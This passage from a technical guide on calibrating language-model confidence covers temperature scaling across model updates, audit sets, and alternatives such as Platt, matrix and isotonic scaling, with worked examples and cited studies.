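The study tested new temperatures on the sequence that mixed several kinds of change, but it didn't test an old temperature on the fine-tuned model. With Llama 3 8B, the old cutoffs lost 33.1 points of coverage. Refitting a temperature for each task reduced the loss to 11.4 points, and refitting the cutoffs reduced it to 1.8. The large gain from new temperatures suggests that the scale of the logits had changed a lot, in which case an old temperature would have been wrong too. The loss that remained after refitting the temperatures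 suggests that the shape of the probabilities had also changed.

Techniques that prevent forgetting limited the accuracy loss to between 1.7 and 4.6 points, but coverage under the old cutoffs still fell by 23 to 30 points.

A milder update had a smaller effect. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a family of models that choose among given options. One of them, Beveridge-Pro-C, is Gemma 4 26B with a small trained adapter, and Beveridge-Pro-C-Web is the same model after further adapter training on web navigation. Jothi fitted a temperature for each type of question.

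| Question type | *T* before web training | *T* after web training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Choice | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Score | 1.2 | 1.0 |

All three temperatures changed, and not all in the same direction. However, the search tried only eight values, and 1.0 and 1.2 are neighbours. A result of 1.0 means the best temperature could be anywhere from about 0.92 to 1.10, and a result of 1.2 means it could be from about 1.10 to 1.34, so the true change could be tiny or as large as 0.4. With two options, moving from 1.0 to 1.2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.86, so using the old temperatures would probably have done little harm here.

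### A new release in the same family

No published experiment seems to fit a temperature on one release and then measure how well it works on the next. Temperatures published for successive models are the nearest substitute. Wang and colleagues fitted temperatures to probabilities that Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote out as text. On voice commands the values were 1.53 and 1.67, so the older one would have worked well on the newer model. On film reviews they were 1.12 and 0.64, and on emotions 1.26 and 0.83. For these two tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident, and Claude 2's temperature would have made it even less confident. Written probabilities may behave differently from logits, but these results show that the correction a model needs can reverse direction between generations.

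Recent open-weight models are at least miscalibrated in the same direction. In the SupportCal experiments on medical questions, ECE before scaling was 32.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and 27.1% for Qwen3 8B, and models in both families are usually strongly overconfident. A temperature fitted on the older model would therefore probably improve the newer one's calibration, though it may well be too high.

Studies of models that grade texts also suggest that versions differ in ways that matter for calibration. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions on essay scoring, and scoring strictness shifted in all five. Scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so a newer version isn't always more accurate on a given task.

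A new model version can be more accurate overall and still get some questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found these errors after updates such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best single predictor of them. The new errors do little damage to calibration if most have low confidence, but they raise the best temperature if they have high confidence.

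### Unannounced changes behind a hosted interface

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the possible changes: fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), distillation into another model, a new system prompt, and more reinforcement learning. Quantization might barely change the best-fitting temperature, whereas more reinforcement learning could change it as much as the original post-training did. A user can't tell from outside which change the provider made.

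Users can detect that a model has changed by tracking its log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and compared the average log-probability of each candidate token with earlier averages. They used averages because the values vary slightly even when the model stays the same. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as existing methods. Such a small change is unlikely to affect calibration much, so a positive result is a reason to check the temperature but doesn't prove that it is wrong. The test also requires log-probabilities, which some newer hosted models don't return.

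### Pinning versions and rerunning an audit set

Pinning means requesting a specific model version instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. For an open-weight model, it means keeping the exact weights and the software that runs them. The prompt needs to stay the same too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as the model and the prompt wording could shift text-labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

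Pinning a hosted model only delays the problem, because providers retire old versions. During the essay-scoring study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers noticed within hours because they regularly sent the model a few fixed prompts at a decoding temperature of 0.

The more important safeguard is an audit set, a fixed collection of labelled examples that we run through every new version before using it. Its examples should resemble current inputs and, like any validation data, be new to the model and the prompt, so private examples are better than a public benchmark. A useful audit has these steps:

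1. Run the old version twice, to learn how much its answers and probabilities vary without any update.
2. Run the new version with the same prompt and store the logits.
3. Apply the old temperature and compare the mean confidence with the accuracy.
4. At the same temperature, compare the observed loss with the expected loss, as in the check on a fitted temperature.
5. For each threshold in use, measure how many answers pass and how many of those are right.
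6. List the examples that changed from right to wrong, with their confidences.
7. Refit *T* on half of the set, use the bootstrap to see whether it differs clearly from the old value, and measure the new calibration on the other half.

Some of the apparent change between versions may be noise, which a repeated run of the old version can measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured both the change and the noise for three families of open-weight judges. Updates changed which items scored in the top 30%, and this change exceeded the noise by 12 to 35 percentage points. But one old Mistral version's results varied so much between runs that noise explained much of its raw difference from the new version.

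Auditors who measured only accuracy would have approved the update at the start of this section, since accuracy rose from 80% to 84%. The other steps show that the new model is overconfident at the old temperature. Its mean confidence is 0.89, and its observed loss is 0.45, compared with an expected loss of 0.35. The threshold check gives the most alarming result, because every review now scores above 0.85 and none did before.

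A larger audit set can reveal a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. With 300 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 2.3 points, so only a gap of 5 points or more stands out clearly. With 1,000 examples, a gap of 2.5 points stands out clearly. More examples also helped when Shihab and colleagues refitted conformal cutoffs after fine-tuning. The remaining coverage loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000.

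A temperature supplied with a model needs the same check. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) refitted the temperature of Laya, the text classifier described earlier, on separate labelled data. The best single value was 0.469, which raises confidence. The temperature supplied with the model had moved confidence in the wrong direction.

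## When is one temperature not enough?

One temperature is not enough when different predictions need different corrections. In the earlier example of 20 film reviews, half have a logit gap of 4 and the model is right on 80% of them, so they need a temperature of 2.89. The other half have a gap of 1 and the model is right on 70% of them, so they need a temperature of 1.18.

| *T* | Confidence, gap 4 (accuracy 0.80) | Confidence, gap 1 (accuracy 0.70) | ECE |
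|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 10.7% |
| 1.18 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 8.4% |
| 2.57 (lowest NLL) | 0.826 | 0.596 | 6.5% |
| 2.89 (lowest ECE) | 0.800 | 0.586 | 5.7% |

The fitted temperature of 2.57 lowers the ECE from 10.7% to 6.5%, but no temperature gets it below 5.7%. More labelled examples wouldn't help, because the remaining error doesn't come from sampling.

Real models can have this problem because they favour some labels, because they are more overconfident on some kinds of input than on others, or because their accuracy rises with the logit gap in a way that no single temperature can match.

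### A bias towards some labels

Suppose a model predicts "positive" for 100 film reviews and "negative" for another 100, always with a logit gap of 2. It is right on 60 of the positive predictions and 90 of the negative ones. The fitted temperature is 1.82, which gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75. The overall accuracy is also 0.75, so the ECE is zero, but the confidence is 15 points too high for positive predictions and 15 points too low for negative ones. Class-wise ECE, which measures calibration separately for each label, is 15%.

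Platt scaling corrects this with its shift. Let *d* be the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Platt scaling sets the probability of "positive" to

$$\sigma(a\,d + b)$$

For these reviews, the best values are *a* = 0.65 and *b* = −0.90, which give confidences of 0.60 and 0.90. The shift would also switch any review with *d* between 0 and 1.38 from "positive" to "negative", which may well raise accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless texts in Hu's experiment, would probably benefit from such a shift.

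With more than two labels, vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and shift, and matrix scaling lets every logit affect every label:

$$\text{vector: } \mathrm{softmax}(v_k z_k + b_k) \qquad\qquad \text{matrix: } \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Both can change predicted labels, as any linear method other than temperature scaling can. They also need more labelled data, because fitting *k* parameters on *n* examples adds about *k*/(2*n*) to the NLL, by the approximation used earlier. The table shows roughly how many examples are needed to keep this increase at 0.005, which is the increase from fitting one temperature on 100 examples.

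| Method | Parameters, 4 labels | Examples | Parameters, 60 labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 800 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 20 | 2,000 | 3,660 | 366,000 |

These figures are slightly too high because some parameters are redundant, but the pattern holds. The examples also have to include every label. With 600 tickets and 60 intents, a typical intent has only ten examples for estimating its shift.

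A penalty on large parameters can greatly reduce the need for data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, first fit an ordinary temperature and then apply

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((I + \mathrm{diag}(v) + M)\,\tilde z + b\bigr)$$

Here *z̃* is the list of tempered logits, *I* is the identity matrix, *v* adjusts each label's own multiplier, *M* holds the effects of labels on one another, and *b* holds the shifts. If *v*, *M* and *b* are all zero, this is plain temperature scaling. The fit penalises large values of all three, and the penalty weakens as examples are added, so with little data the method stays close to a single temperature.

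The 1,365 experiments compared the methods using seven kinds of model on 65 tabular data sets. The table shows the average change in test scores after calibration.

| Method | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Vector scaling with penalty | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
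| Matrix scaling with penalty | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Penalised matrix scaling was the only method that beat all the others by a statistically significant margin, but it lowered NLL by an average of only 0.006 compared with using one temperature. On image classifiers with 100 classes, the gain was also small for the four newer networks (0.006 to 0.027) and large only for LeNet-5, a much older design (0.139). Without a penalty, matrix scaling raised the NLL of these classifiers by 8 to 38. None of the experiments used language models, so it's unclear how much they would gain.

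Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the bias without any labelled validation data. We replace the review in the prompt with a meaningless text such as "N/A" and record the label probabilities *c_k*. If the model still prefers one label, that preference can't come from the review. For each real review, we then divide the label probabilities *p_k* by these values and rescale:

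$$p'_k = \frac{p_k/c_k}{\sum_j p_j/c_j}$$

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". For a review with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, dividing by *c_k* and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the prediction changes to "negative". Dividing by *c_k* is the same as subtracting log *c_k* from each logit, so it shifts the logits in the same way as the bias terms in vector scaling.

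Contextual calibration is mainly meant to improve accuracy. With no worked examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 47.4% to 57.4% on question types. Recalibrating a modern model would probably have a much smaller effect, since GPT-3 was a base model from 2020. The method doesn't involve comparing confidence with accuracy, so the new probabilities may still be overconfident. If labelled examples are available, it is worth fitting a temperature after the division.

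### Overconfidence that varies between inputs

If some inputs need a higher temperature than others, we can let the temperature depend on the input *x*:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z/T(x)\bigr)$$

The simplest alternative to a single temperature is a separate one for each known group, such as each language, task or number of answer options. Each group then needs its own labelled examples. Other methods predict the temperature. Thermometer, for example, predicts one for each task. Like a single temperature, these approaches don't change accuracy, but they can change how inputs rank by confidence, even when there are only two labels.

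Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for every token. They add one transformer layer, which takes the model's last hidden states as input and outputs a number τ at each position. The temperature is *e*^(−τ), which is always positive. They trained this layer on answers to general instructions, using a loss that depends on whether the model's top token is right:

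$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log q_y & \text{if the top token is right} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i\in V}\log q_i & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here *q* is the tempered probability, *y* is the true token, *V* is the vocabulary and α balances the two cases. When the model is wrong, the loss favours more equal probabilities, whereas the ordinary NLL could reward more confidence in some wrong predictions.

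The table shows the ECE on MMLU, where Xie and colleagues computed confidence over the answer letters only. They fitted every method on the same instruction data.

| Model | Unscaled | One *T* | Vector scaling | Adaptive *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 29.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 22.8% | 17.5% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen Chat 7B | 14.1% | 9.3% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

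Adaptive temperatures do far better here, but much of their advantage comes from the new loss and from the data used to fit the single temperature. When Xie and colleagues trained the added layer with the ordinary NLL, the ECE of the smaller Llama was 22.6%. Letting the temperature vary therefore lowered ECE by about 4 points compared with a single temperature, and the new loss lowered it by another 10. The single temperature was also at a disadvantage because it was fitted on free-text instructions. In the Thermometer experiments, one temperature fitted on other exam subjects gave the same model an average ECE of 11.9%.

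The weight α also controls overall confidence. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 19.7% to 11.3%. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 because a higher value did worse on a second benchmark, so the choice drew on results from the test tasks. With a large vocabulary, 0.5 is sensible because the loss is lowest when confidence almost equals accuracy, provided all the other tokens have equal logits. With only two labels, however, the same loss is lowest at a confidence of (1 + accuracy)/2, which is 0.90 for a model that is right 80% of the time. Temperatures for label probabilities should therefore be fitted with the ordinary NLL.

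### A curve of the wrong shape

With two labels, temperature scaling assumes that the log-odds of being right are proportional to the gap between the logits. A gap of zero then means 50% accuracy, and a gap four times as large means log-odds four times as large. In the set of 20 reviews, the log-odds are 0.85 at a gap of 1 but only 1.39 at a gap of 4, far below the 3.4 that proportionality would predict.

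A shift can help here too, but we have to apply it to a different score, the gap *g* between the predicted label and the other label. Setting the confidence to σ(0.18*g* + 0.67) gives 0.70 and 0.80, so the ECE is zero. This version of Platt scaling estimates the probability that the answer is right, whichever label it is. It has only two parameters and can't change the prediction. A shift towards "positive" wouldn't help with these reviews if the errors were equally common for both labels.

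Sometimes a straight line is not enough either. Berta and colleagues show this for a score *d* that follows a bell curve within each of two classes. Let the classes be equally common, with means *m*₁ and *m*₀ and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₀. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of class 1 are

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}-\frac{1}{s_1^2}\right)d^2 + \left(\frac{m_1}{s_1^2}-\frac{m_0}{s_0^2}\right)d + c$$

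where *c* is a constant. The squared term disappears only if the two standard deviations are equal. Suppose positive reviews have a mean of 2 and negative ones a mean of −2, both with a standard deviation of 3. The right correction is then a temperature of 2.25. If the standard deviation for negative reviews is only 2, a score of 4 should give "positive" a probability of 0.98, but a score of −4 should give "negative" only 0.87. A temperature always gives these two reviews the same confidence.

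In experiments with two classes, adding the squared term gave better results than temperature scaling or Platt scaling. The full version for *K* labels was not tested because it has *K*³ + *K*² + *K* parameters (84 for four labels and about 220,000 for 60). If the logits have the same spread and correlations in every class, matrix scaling is enough.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any formula for the curve. It finds the non-decreasing function *f* that best predicts whether answers are right:

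$$\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - r_i\bigr)^2$$

Isotonic regression sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups where accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle two accuracies are out of order, so both groups get their average, 0.7, as their new confidence. Histogram binning is cruder because it fixes the bins in advance.

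Both methods can fit any rising curve if they have enough data. With little data, isotonic regression overfits, as it did in Khan and Misri's test. It also creates ties by merging confidence levels, which leaves users fewer thresholds to choose from. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studied stated confidence with 200 calibration questions per task and found that isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one. Applied to the top label's confidence, isotonic regression leaves predictions unchanged, but fitting a separate curve for each label can change them. Isotonic regression can also give a label zero probability, and it had the worst NLL of any method in Berta and colleagues' tabular experiments.

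For yes-or-no questions, *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) recommends the Venn–Abers predictor, which is based on isotonic regression. For each new question, it fits the regression twice, once as if the true answer were "yes" and once as if it were "no". A wide gap between the two probabilities suggests there are too few similar examples. The temperature doesn't affect the result, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and changing the temperature doesn't change that order when there are two labels.

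### Why the comparisons disagree

Published comparisons reach different conclusions about whether a single temperature is enough. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies apply the temperature to the probabilities for every label, while others apply it to a single score for whether the answer is right.

Shen's study is the clearest case of a single number. It tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model wrote an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Temperature scaling turned the stated confidence *c* into

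$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

If *c* is above 0.5, the scaled confidence is above 0.5 for every *T*. A model whose stated confidence is always above 50% but which is right less than half the time therefore can't be calibrated this way, and its ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and task, the search for *T* reached its upper limit of 100. The table shows the ECE for four of the combinations.

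| Model and questions | Accuracy | Unscaled | One *T* | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 68.7% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 63.1% | 28.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, science | 75.0% | 22.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 26.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |

Platt scaling's shift matters mainly when accuracy is below 50%. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight of the nine combinations below that level. In the other 13, Platt scaling did better in seven, temperature scaling did better in five, and they tied in one. Shen states that Platt scaling was better throughout, but the paper's results don't support this.

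This limit of 50% comes from treating a question with several options as a choice between right and wrong. With four options, the highest label probability can fall to 0.25, so a high temperature could have brought Gemma 3 1B's confidence close to its accuracy of 25.5%. But neither a higher temperature nor Platt scaling would make that model useful. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.516, barely better than chance, so Platt scaling gave almost every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy.

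Generated code raises the same issue, because the probability isn't divided among a fixed list of labels. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose Platt scaling over temperature scaling because it adds a shift. It computes confidence as σ(*wp* + β), where *w* is the slope, β is the shift, and *p* is a score between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability of any token in the new code. Without β, a positive *w* could never give a confidence below 0.5, although many of the revisions may be wrong. They also had enough examples (1,615 to 1,917) to fit separate slopes and shifts for clusters of similar inputs. The separate fits improved calibration most on changes requested by code reviewers, and less on repairs of bugs and security flaws.

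A single score also makes it easy to add other evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, wanted to know whether a generated database query was right. They sampled 20 queries per question and counted how often each clause appeared. They then fitted

$$\sigma(w_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_m s_m)$$

on about 1,000 examples, where the *s* values are these frequencies. This gave better calibration than Platt scaling on the model's probability alone. It also made it easier to detect wrong queries, which no increasing function of a single score can do. They suggest that the number of examples should grow with the square of the number of signals.

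With label probabilities, the choice of method seems less important. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration on Llama 3.3 70B, using rescaled probabilities for the letters A to D. Beta calibration gives log *p* and log(1 − *p*) separate multipliers and adds a shift. All four methods substantially lowered the calibration error on MMLU and TruthfulQA without changing the predictions, and they often helped further after fine-tuning that had already improved calibration. The paper does not identify a best method. Llama 3.3 70B is strong enough to avoid the problem that small models have with stated confidence, and the questions have few labels, so we should expect one temperature to work well.

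The other source of disagreement is the data used for fitting. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested free-text answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning and derived a confidence for each group. One temperature for all tokens worked better overall than Xie and colleagues' adaptive method or a separate multiplier and shift for each token in the vocabulary. On questions about a given passage, for example, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.78 with one temperature, 0.67 with separate multipliers and shifts, and 0.58 with adaptive temperatures. Temperature can improve the AUROC this much because it changes the sampled text, which it doesn't do when confidence comes from label probabilities.

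Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 examples per data set for fitting, so a lack of data doesn't explain this result. They suggest that the flexible methods overfit filler words, which lowers the average loss per token without improving confidence in the meaning of an answer. They also trained the flexible methods with a learning rate ten times lower, so these methods may not have reached their best settings. In addition, they fitted the single temperature on the same kind of questions as the test, while Xie and colleagues fitted theirs on unrelated instructions, where it had little chance of working well.

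### When the classes overlap

Sometimes the logits no longer contain the information needed to correct the model's confidence. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies models that have fitted every training label with high confidence, even where the labels are partly random. Suppose half the tickets about failed payments belong in billing and half in technical faults, and nothing in the text shows which. A model trained until it makes no mistakes on the training tickets learns one confident label for each. It then gives a similar new ticket the same label with the same confidence, and its logits no longer reflect the correct probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

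A temperature can lower the confidence to 0.5, but it can't move the other half of the probability to the right label. With 100 labels, if the other 99 have equal logits, each gets 0.005. The average NLL is then 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities. With four labels, it would be 1.24. Chidambaram and Ge prove that this kind of error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even if we choose *T* with full knowledge of the true probabilities. When a fixed share of the inputs lies in regions where classes overlap, the tempered model's error eventually grows at the same rate as the error of random guessing.

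The theorem covers the whole list of probabilities, but the ECE in the ticket example would be zero because the top label's confidence of 0.5 is correct. The theorem also assumes that the logits of all the other labels stay close together. A language model that is only prompted has not memorised the task's labels, and it would probably give the second plausible queue a much higher logit than the other 98. The result seems more relevant to a model fine-tuned for many passes over noisy labels.

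Their experiments make temperature scaling look worse than it is. On two heavily overlapping classes, the average NLL after scaling was 4.30. A very high temperature gives both labels a probability of 0.5 and an NLL of 0.69 on any data, so the search for the best temperature must have stopped far from the minimum. The experiments followed Guo and colleagues' original implementation. Berta and colleagues found a convergence problem in that implementation, which its developers have since fixed.

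Chidambaram and Ge recommend changing the training instead. Mixup trains a model on blends of two inputs with blended labels, which discourages full confidence in the regions between training examples. On the same overlapping classes, Mixup had an NLL of 0.82, and a version that blends five inputs had 0.74. Both are slightly worse than giving the two labels equal probability, which is close to the best possible when the classes are almost identical.
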